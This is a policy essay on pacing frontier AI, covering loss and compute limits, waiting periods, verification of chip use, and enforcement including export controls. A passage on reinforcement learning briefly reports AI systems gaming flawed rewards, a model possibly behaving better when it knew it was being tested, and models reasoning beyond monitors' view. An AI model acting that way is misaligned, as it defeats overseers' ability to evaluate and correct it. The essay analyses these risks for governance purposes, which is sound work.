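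On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear as loss falls from about 0.70 to 0.68, but does not know what they will be. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after the November model, and 0.68 after about four months. A first limit on training compute would have to be agreed very soon to make any difference.

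Kaplan has three objections. The first is that loss doesn't register gains from reinforcement learning. The scores below come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, as 机器之心 reports them:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". The lack of an upper bound is a serious weakness in a limit meant to keep capability down.

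Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no cost, by changing how training winds down or by training the model partly on a goal other than predicting the next token. Customers don't pay for low loss, but to get a poor score on a broad capability test, a company would have to sell a worse product or cheat deliberately. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have infinite loss. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

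Even honestly reported loss figures are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. A common test that measured loss per character of a shared text could fix this. But such a test would be at a disadvantage between rival governments, because someone would have to run it on the model itself, while outsiders can estimate compute from hardware.

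The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Any flaw in the rewards can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. Anthropic ran an automated audit of misaligned behaviour on four recent models, and scores improved with size, from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for the test. More pretraining also carries a risk, because models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, and monitors rely on reading that reasoning.

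Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues agree that a limit on loss would be incomplete, but they would still adopt one because it would slow development and companies could amend the standard later. Their approach seems right for a promise among a few companies. A treaty is much harder to amend, so its drafters have more reason to insist on the broader measures from the start.

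### Making new models wait before they do AI research

None of these limits directly restrains the use of AI to speed up algorithmic progress. AI companies have long used models for routine research tasks such as writing code to filter data, and at the other extreme, a model might one day build its successor without human involvement. Amodei wants the law to draw a line between these uses by imposing a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a developer couldn't use it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the period substantially.

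Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said the wait could get longer over time. The company has also postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per model generation almost worthless. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from the point of no return, the waits add up to 84 days. The actual delay may be shorter, because this figure assumes that research stops during each wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the model, a 14-day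 wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, because researchers kept working with the best model already in use, which was only slightly weaker. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might gain a year or two.

Besides the delay itself, a wait gives evaluators time to examine a model before it starts shaping its successors. Two weeks is short for that, but 90 days could be useful. Häggström also objects that Anthropic will adopt the longer wait only if its competitors do. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should delay unconditionally. Amodei believes that safe AI is possible and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A longer wait wouldn't fully satisfy either of them, because Häggström wants companies to stop and Amodei doesn't want Anthropic to slow down much on its own.

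### A falling threshold, or slower research

An accord could also keep its compute cap and lower it as methods improve. If training became six times more efficient each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^23 after one year, 2.8 × 10^22 after two and 4.6 × 10^21 after three to hold capability constant. By then the smallest prohibited run would cost less than $5,000 at today's prices, and sixteen H100s could complete it in about eight days. A rule aimed at a few large companies would then apply to university departments and hobbyists, and inspectors would have to monitor far more hardware.

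Nobody knows how fast the cap should fall either. If it fell sixfold a year while methods improved only threefold, after three years it would be eight times stricter than intended. If methods improved twentyfold a year, it would be about 37 times looser than intended. A review body could adjust the cap after testing new models instead of following a schedule, but it would need to know about methods that companies keep secret.

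The alternative is to slow algorithmic progress. If restrictions cut the yearly gain from sixfold to 1.5-fold, training would take about 11 years to become a hundred times more efficient, instead of 2.6. Larsen and colleagues want such restrictions alongside any limit on loss, because otherwise companies would keep finding better methods that they weren't yet allowed to use. Someone could steal these methods, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit ended. But the restrictions would have serious drawbacks. More efficient training saves electricity and makes AI affordable for poorer users, and a ban on publishing efficiency gains would restrict ordinary science. It would also block some safety research, since the same experiment can show how to control a model and how to improve it.

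A milder version would limit the compute that companies spend on research into stronger models, without banning any ideas. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) tries to define which work would count. It favors a broad definition, even though this would cover some harmless projects, because companies would relabel their work to escape a narrow one. It would exempt some safety research and product development, and it treats work that needs little compute as negligible. Treating that work as negligible is reasonable while important experiments need large clusters, but it would no longer be if AI systems learned to find the same improvements with small ones.

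## How could anyone check that the limit is being kept?

A government that obeyed a compute cap while its rival secretly broke it would lose ground without becoming any safer. States are therefore unlikely to sign an accord without verification, meaning ways to check that other parties are complying. The checks don't have to be perfect. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI aim to make violations far harder, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. A state training openly on 100,000 H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. To stretch that to eight years, the accord would have to leave the state with no more than 1,000 unmonitored chips.

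Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into three jobs: making sure that new chips go only to monitored facilities, finding existing undeclared chips, and preventing prohibited work at the monitored facilities. For each job, they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the size of training run or facility below which the available methods stop working. They compared eight proposals and found that most attention goes to the monitored facilities, although the search for undeclared chips is likely to fail first.

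### Counting chips from the factory onwards

Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory. The firms that package, ship and install the chips would document every transfer, and a registry would record who owns each chip and where it is. Inspectors would then visit data centres, check a random sample of chips against the registry, and install cameras to check whether anyone moves chips between visits.

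Governments could do all of this with existing technology. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that a registry and inspections would take less than a year to set up, and joint monitoring of data centre exits less than two. The main obstacle is political, because governments would have to let foreign inspectors in. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to work even under a very low cap, since inspectors would follow each chip individually. If tracking failed, governments could halt chip production at the few existing plants. This judgement covers only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

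Chips sold before the accord are harder to account for, because nobody has tracked them centrally. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. It searched only for large facilities, and those it found house just 15% of the chips. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers.

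These are gaps in public information, and most of the missing chips are probably in ordinary use. A government could demand sales records that Epoch AI can't see. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million chips might remain unexplained after further tracing. A million chips as fast as the H100 could perform 10^26 operations in three days, so a registry alone would not be enough.

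### Finding undeclared data centres

Satellites can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat, and the cooling towers or chillers that remove it look out of place on a fairly small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an automated classifier for satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed every one below. At smaller sites, the cooling equipment resembles that of ordinary commercial buildings.

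Electricity records would give inspectors a list of places to visit by showing which ones have large, steady loads. Koopmanschap and Barten quote an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but many smelters and paper mills do too. Intelligence agencies could use informants and intercepted communications to shorten the list.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that data centres can be detected down to roughly 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide them. If a state is trying, they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic and suggest that a search for data centres might work above 50,000 chips, so they would rely on tracking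 chips instead.

Whether this is good enough depends on the cap. Four of the eight proposals specify an amount of training to prohibit: MIRI's is 10^24 FLOP, another's is 10^25 and two have 10^27. At 40% of peak speed, a hidden site would reach each level in the following times:

| Cap (FLOP) | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
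| 10^26 | 8 years | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 10^27 | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

Under a cap of 10^27, a site at the breaking point would have to run for eight years, long enough for its staff to expose it and its chips to become obsolete. Under MIRI's cap, it would need only three days. A low cap leaves a wider margin of safety but is much harder to enforce. Because algorithmic progress forces the cap down over time, an accord that began with a cap that was easy to enforce would gradually become unenforceable. Tracking all new chips would help, because inspectors would then only have to find the stock that was hidden when the accord began, and its owners couldn't replace it.

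### Establishing what declared chips are doing

An inspector can't tell by looking at a declared chip whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the operator must show that each job was what it was declared to be, and that the declared jobs account for all the time the chips were running. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence and interviews with staff.

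The operator would keep workload records listing every job, the chips it used and how long it ran. An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations in an hour, and a site with 10,000 of them has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. If the cap were 10^24 FLOP, a run of that size would need only 0.8% of those hours, so the operator would have to account for more than 99% of them to show that no such run took place. If the cap were 10^26 FLOP, it would have to account for only about a fifth.

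Cloud companies already keep much of the information needed to check a compute limit, because they use it for billing. In the European study *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for it, but around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and some cloud companies also build frontier models. Regulators could also compare a developer's two estimates of its training compute with each other and with its electricity use. Erben and colleagues would treat a mismatch of more than tenfold as evidence of false reporting. This test would catch only gross understatement, and the developer supplies most of the numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that regulators depend on self-reporting for now because no technical method of verifying training is in use.

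**Re-running samples.** A more direct check is to repeat some of the work. During training, the operator saves copies of the model at intervals and keeps the code and data used in between. An inspector picks a stretch at random, runs it again from the earlier copy and sees whether the result matches the later one. If a share q of the declared work is false, the chance that at least one of n samples exposes it is

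1 − (1 − q)^n

If 1% of the work is false, 300 samples give a 95% chance of catching some of it, however much work the site does. This assumes that a re-run always exposes a false record, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

The inspectors also need a computer on which to do the re-runs. The operator must be confident that it won't leak the operator's model, and the inspectors must be confident that its results haven't been falsified. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how hostile states could arrange this. Devices called network taps record a short code calculated from the traffic between chips. The operator keeps the full data but can't change it later without creating a mismatch with the code. Inspectors then pick random parts of the data, which the operator enters into a sealed evaluation system that returns only an answer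 in an agreed format. Repeated calculations and physical monitoring protect the system from tampering by either side. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* sets out the same design, with the goal of making any evasion either very likely to be detected or too small to matter.

Engineers have begun to build such systems. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps and re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (August 2026). The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team attacks the verification methods and publishes the results, including failures.

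**Network limits.** Chips training a model together continually exchange large amounts of data, whereas a chip running a finished model mostly sends out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. Inspectors could confirm the wiring by looking at it and leaving cameras in place, without seeing any code. A group of 128 H100s would need about 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only seven and a half months to reach 10^24. The method needs only small changes to existing equipment, but it would hinder legitimate work with images and video, and new training methods that need less communication would weaken it.

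Network limits work best when the agreement bans all new training but lets people keep using existing models. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) compares checking that chips run only permitted models with checking training itself, which is technically harder but would let some training continue. AI Futures Project recommends starting with the easier checks on which models chips run. Lui's warning against relying on them entirely seems right for any agreement that permits training below a cap, because inspectors would eventually have to measure training runs.

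**Security features in chips.** Some AI chips, including the H100, can already run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read. Future versions might keep a tamper-proof log of their work or run only with a licence. A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering a signal from a server at a known location. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. But each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and nobody knows whether a capable intelligence agency could extract that key from current chips. Scher and Thiergart think a small security processor next to the AI chip is more promising in the near term. Both would sit inside an enclosure that disables the AI chip if anyone tampers with it. Engineers could add this to chips already in use.

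One party can also run an agreed program on its private data and use a cryptographic method, called a zero-knowledge proof, to show the other that the result is correct without revealing the data, as a Lawfare article on oversight between the United States and China explains. The other party would then not need to re-run the computation. In earlier studies, researchers considered these proofs impractical for frontier models, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues dispute this.

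| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Chip registry, counting and inspections | Possible now; under a year to set up |
| Satellites and intelligence | In use; weak below about 10,000 H100s |
| Whistleblower schemes and interviews | Possible now |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Exist; regulators lack access to many |
| Network limits | Existing equipment with small changes |
| Re-running samples, with network taps | Prototype, on racks of chips |
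| Power meters and other sensors | Research; unsolved technical problems |
| Security processor added to existing chips | Two to three years |
| Location checks by signal timing | Two to four years |
| Strong security built into new chips | Three to five years, then time to replace old chips |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | Research; practicality disputed |

The estimates in years come from Scher and Thiergart (2024) and assume that someone funds the work. The field is still small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that a meeting on these methods in May drew just over 100 researchers and engineers. Baker and colleagues think six working layers are achievable, but expect that determined states could get around the technical ones until research advances substantially.

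### Whistleblowers and resident inspectors

The most readily available checks rely on people, because a secret training project needs engineers and any of them might report it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests following the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An agreement could also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. How well this would work depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. A large company would find it hard to keep such a secret, but a military programme with a few dozen carefully chosen staff might manage it.

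Outside evaluators could also work permanently inside AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes the same for the organisations most able to break the rules. An evaluator who attends meetings and talks to staff every day can notice things that no log would show. But a few people can't read all of a company's code, so Scher proposes having AI systems screen it and pass on only what looks suspicious. Inspectors would then have to make sure that the screening covered everything and that nobody had deceived the AI.

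A weaker form of inspection is about to begin in the United States. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. These auditors could show how much an outsider can learn from inside a frontier developer. But a rival government would be very unlikely to accept their findings, because the companies choose and pay them. Under an international agreement, the inspectors would have to come from an international body or the rival government.

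### Auditing how companies divide their compute

Some pacing proposals limit how much of a company's compute goes into building stronger models, instead of limiting individual training runs. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how an auditor could check this. The company logs every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip and the hours, and for research jobs the code and data as well. It converts different chips to a common unit and sorts the jobs, partly by AI and partly by hand, into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. It then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor verifies them. Dean and Larsen illustrate a possible slowdown with these figures:

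| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Improving capabilities | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts towards capabilities. Each report would also describe a random sample of projects from the other research, for example 30, chosen in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of that compute really went into capabilities, the sample would include at least one such project 96% of the time. The auditor would still have to recognise it from the description, and many projects are borderline.

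Dean and Larsen say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even then. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a reported 20% might really be 26%, which is still far below 66%. But the same error would exceed the entire allowance under AI Futures Project's option of allowing only 5% for stronger models. The method is therefore better at confirming a large cut than at enforcing a strict limit.

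Larsen and Dean (2026), in a blog version of the proposal, estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI-driven progress by a year. They don't think a year is enough and would use it to set up a more lasting agreement. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost every pacing plan short of switching off the chips needs audits like these. Amodei's waiting period, for example, needs them because confirming that a new model isn't doing AI research requires knowing what all the company's chips are doing.

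Within one country, the law can punish a company for false reports, and Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to carry real liability as soon as possible. A foreign government lacks that protection and would need to verify the logs against the hardware, but the methods for establishing what declared chips are doing are unfinished.

### Checking a ban on research

Restrictions on research are harder to verify than limits on training, because testing a new idea often needs very few chips. Scher (2026) cites a study that found about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. No known method could find every cluster of that size, and such clusters fall below even MIRI's registration threshold of 16 H100s.

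Scher lists 28 possible measures, ranging from whistleblowing and search warrants to advance registration of research plans. The more promising ones focus on resources that researchers still need. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a covert group would eventually want a large cluster, and most of those would be monitored. Inspectors could require developers to submit the code for every large training run and check it for undeclared methods. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut total effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative.

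Inspectors can learn about a hidden project from interviews with its staff or from informants, but automation could remove much of this advantage. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a hidden project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, and it might have no staff. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest part of the problem and is unsure how easy verification would be overall. A government that wanted to restrict research would therefore have a better chance if it acted before AI systems did most of the work.

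### Secrets, military sites and confidence

The checks that reveal the most about what a chip is doing also expose the most secrets. Re-running a training job exposes code and model parameters, which some governments may come to guard as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons. Counting chips and inspecting cables exposes very little about a model, but gives inspectors less evidence of what the chips are doing. Cryptography and sealed evaluation systems might eventually give inspectors detailed evidence while keeping the model secret, but neither side has much reason to trust them with its best model until they have withstood attacks by well-funded experts.

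Military sites are the most difficult to check because no government would want a rival's inspectors in its military data centres. But a known site that nobody may inspect is as useful for breaking the cap as a hidden one. A site with 10,000 H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. As one compromise, an agreement could limit the number of chips each military holds and check deliveries through the factory registry, without letting inspectors inside. *Verification for International AI Governance* warns of severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. An accord on training could exclude these devices, because a drone runs a finished model and doesn't train a frontier one.

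Scher warns that surveillance of chips and researchers could also be used for purposes such as political repression and the suppression of legitimate research. To reduce these dangers, Baker and colleagues would verify only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and would require several parties to approve any enforcement through the hardware. MIRI's much lower limits would remove most of the protection that comes from verifying only large projects.

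If states signed an accord today, they would have to rely on the cruder methods. David (in Somerville) (2026), a non-specialist, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and checking them with inspectors and satellites. That would work at the sites inspectors know about, since a chip without power can't train anything, but it would also cut off people and businesses that use existing models. Better tools would let the data centres reopen under supervision, so governments that might want a pause have good reason to pay for the prototypes now.

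## What could be done about those who break the accord or never join?

When inspectors find a violation, the possible responses depend on who is responsible. A company that breaks its own country's law can be taken to court there. No court can force a powerful state to comply if it cheats on an accord or leaves it, and a state that never joined has not broken any commitment.

### Companies

A government's simplest tool is a licence that it can revoke if a company breaks the conditions. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four require an authority to approve training runs in advance and two require developers or users to hold a licence.

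Fines are harder to set. To deter a company from building a prohibited model, a fine must exceed the gain the company expects divided by the chance it sees of getting caught. If the company expects to gain $10 billion and sees a 50% chance of getting caught, the fine must exceed $20 billion. A fine based on worldwide revenue, as in Anthropic's June proposal, might reach that level for Google, but it would mean little to a new company that has raised billions from investors and has no revenue yet.

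Penalties for individuals avoid that problem. Scher and colleagues propose that each member state empower an agency to punish prohibited research severely enough to deter it. They cite as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which provides for fines and prison for disclosing nuclear secrets. They also suggest that states might extend the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. The draft presumes that unauthorised training above the limits has this aim. That presumption makes sense in a dispute between governments, but a criminal court should require proof of the defendant's intent. Money may work better than prison for many researchers. From 1994 an international centre kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs, and a ban on frontier research would also put many specialists out of work.

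Cutting off a company's chips is faster than taking it to court. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that once an accord has gathered chips into monitored facilities, the operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. The MIRI draft also requires 14 days' notice and official approval for every transfer of AI chips, so an offender couldn't easily buy more. But a frontier developer also uses its chips to serve customers. A government would hesitate to switch off a system that hospitals and banks rely on, so a threat to stop only the training would be more credible.

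All of this assumes a government that wants to enforce the rules. Under the draft, a state that discovers a prohibited training run on its territory must halt and report it. If the state protects its leading company instead, the dispute becomes one between governments.

### Member states that cheat

Scher and colleagues' draft sets out a ladder of responses when a member is suspected of a violation. The first is a request for an explanation, which the suspected state must acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days. The next is a challenge inspection. The state has 24 hours to let inspectors in, and meanwhile officials from another member may search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk on an earlier version of the draft,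 gives precedents for the higher steps.

| Step | Who can take it under the draft | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | Any member | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Challenge inspection | United States and China jointly | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Extra monitoring | United States and China jointly | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 |
| Surrender of AI chips | United States and China jointly | Disarmament of Iraq after 1991 |
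| Sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans | Any member; the two can jointly call for sanctions | UN measures against North Korea |
| Cyber sabotage | Any member with credible evidence | Stuxnet, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010 |
| Seizure or air strikes | Any member with credible evidence | Strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, June 2025 |

These deadlines are short by diplomatic standards but leave enough time for a prohibited training run. During the five days allowed for an explanation, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could perform 1.7 × 10^24 operations, well over the draft's limit of 10^24. Inspectors might then find proof of the run, but the model could already be on a drive somewhere else.

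The middle steps of the ladder have a more serious flaw. The draft's Executive Council acts by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own data centres, a finding that they had cheated, or an order to surrender chips. These steps would work against Brazil or France, but not against the two countries with the most advanced developers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it.

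Force, by contrast, requires no vote. Any member with credible evidence may act alone, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. A government whose inspection request was vetoed could impose its own sanctions or appeal to the UN Security Council, where both countries also have a veto. After that, the only step left in the text is sabotage or attack. Barring each state from voting on its own case would give both governments more options before resorting to either.

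For most other members, losing benefits would be a strong threat. The draft gives members a presumption of approval when they buy AI chips and allows them to run those chips under supervision. A country that imports all its chips could lose access to new ones as soon as the Council withdrew its approval, long before broader sanctions hurt its economy.

### States that never join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries halted but nobody stopped developers elsewhere, the next closest would probably catch up within a couple of years. An accord between the two therefore needs some way to restrain outsiders.

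The draft accord relies mainly on export controls. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to any state outside the agreement. They would also need authorisation to sell outsiders any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better. These include the processors in modern phones and laptops, so even a reluctant government would have a strong reason to join. But a strict embargo would also punish that country's whole population.

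Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet, although the drafters would consider banning this too. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, three include export controls on AI chips, two include measures to detect illegal trade and only one restricts outsiders' use of cloud computing. Smuggling and remote access are the two main ways around existing export controls.

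### What American export controls have achieved

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The original rule covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data very quickly. Nvidia then designed two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, that exchanged data more slowly, and a year later the government dropped the data-exchange test to close the loophole. The government has also loosened the policy at times. In December 2025, Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200, an improved H100, to approved Chinese buyers.

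Nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled into China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that the number for 2024 was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. Prosecutors have since charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, that sum would buy 80,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 operations in 36 days.

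Nvidia long denied that anyone was diverting its most advanced chips to China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee he now believed chips were being smuggled. Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. Huang testified that he learned in 2024 of a government investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

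Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He added in his written statement that the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Both points may be true, which is a difficulty for an accord because a seller can follow every rule and still lose track of its chips two or three resales later. The committee is also asking what the government did, and has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

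Checks on chips' locations could expose a diversion sooner. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, proposed requiring such checks for exported AI chips. Nvidia has deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence that Huang says helps detect smuggling. But the Megaspeed case suggests that a customer with something to hide will refuse a voluntary check, so governments would probably have to make them a condition of sale.

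Companies can also use restricted chips remotely, without smuggling them. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The controls do not prevent this, because American export law covers the sale of a chip and not its use from another country. In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the committee's chairman, Senator Tim Scott, complained of the same practice in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Under an accord, this practice would be easier to stop than smuggling, because the data centres are large, their owners are known and inspectors could require records of who uses them.

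The controls have nevertheless had an effect. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories call the compute shortage a main constraint and blame the controls for it. It also estimates that American models are at least several months ahead. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so its interpretation deserves some caution, but the executives' complaints are hard to explain if the controls don't matter.

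Enforcing a cap, however, would require stopping far more smuggling than holding a rival back does. The central estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips is less than 1% of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide, but if they were as fast as H100s, they could together reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about five hours. An accord would have some advantages over the present controls, since it would track every chip from the factory and more governments would help enforce it.

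### Chinese chips, old chips and copied models

An embargo can only deny a country what it doesn't make itself. Anthropic cites an analysis forecasting that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese factories lack extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and cannot yet make fast memory at scale. Some critics think export controls encourage China to overcome these problems. Anthropic replies that Beijing's large investments in chips began years before the controls and have still not closed the gap.

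The percentage is falling mainly because Nvidia is growing. If Nvidia more than doubles its production in 2027, Huawei's will rise too. For every million H100-equivalents that Nvidia makes in 2026, Huawei would make 40,000, which could perform 10^24 operations in 17 hours or 10^26 in 72 days. China could therefore fall further behind in a race and still have enough chips to break any cap in the treaty drafts. Denying chips to a country with no chip industry could keep it below such a cap, but China would have to agree to one.

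Secret chip factories are a smaller concern for now. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a plant able to make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to hide. Algorithmic progress could eventually make simpler chips good enough, but they expect that even then a hidden factory would be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

An embargo also does nothing about chips a country already has. Scher and colleagues put the useful life of an AI chip at only a few years, so a country cut off today would lose capacity gradually as its hardware aged. In the meantime, it could train any model its remaining chips could handle.

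Models are even harder to withhold. Anyone who has downloaded a model's parameters can copy them indefinitely and remove its safeguards. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers have also used thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill models they could not download. Members of an accord could forbid their companies to serve outsiders, but fraudulent accounts are a way around such a ban. Distillation still requires chips, so a chip embargo would slow, but not stop, an outsider that relied on copying.

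### Sabotage and force

The most contested article of the MIRI draft would let a member use cyberattacks, seizures or air strikes against a state trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that state had joined. These "Protective Actions" would be a last resort. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, name its targets and stop once the threat had ended. It could not annex territory or try to change the regime, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

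The argument for threatening to end a government's AI project starts from the claim that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. A government that thinks the technology will make it rich and safe might accept sanctions to get it, much as North Korea did to get nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues conclude that only the prospect of losing the project would deter such a government. They would write the threat into the treaty because states might act on it even if the treaty left it out, and clear conditions make misuse less likely.

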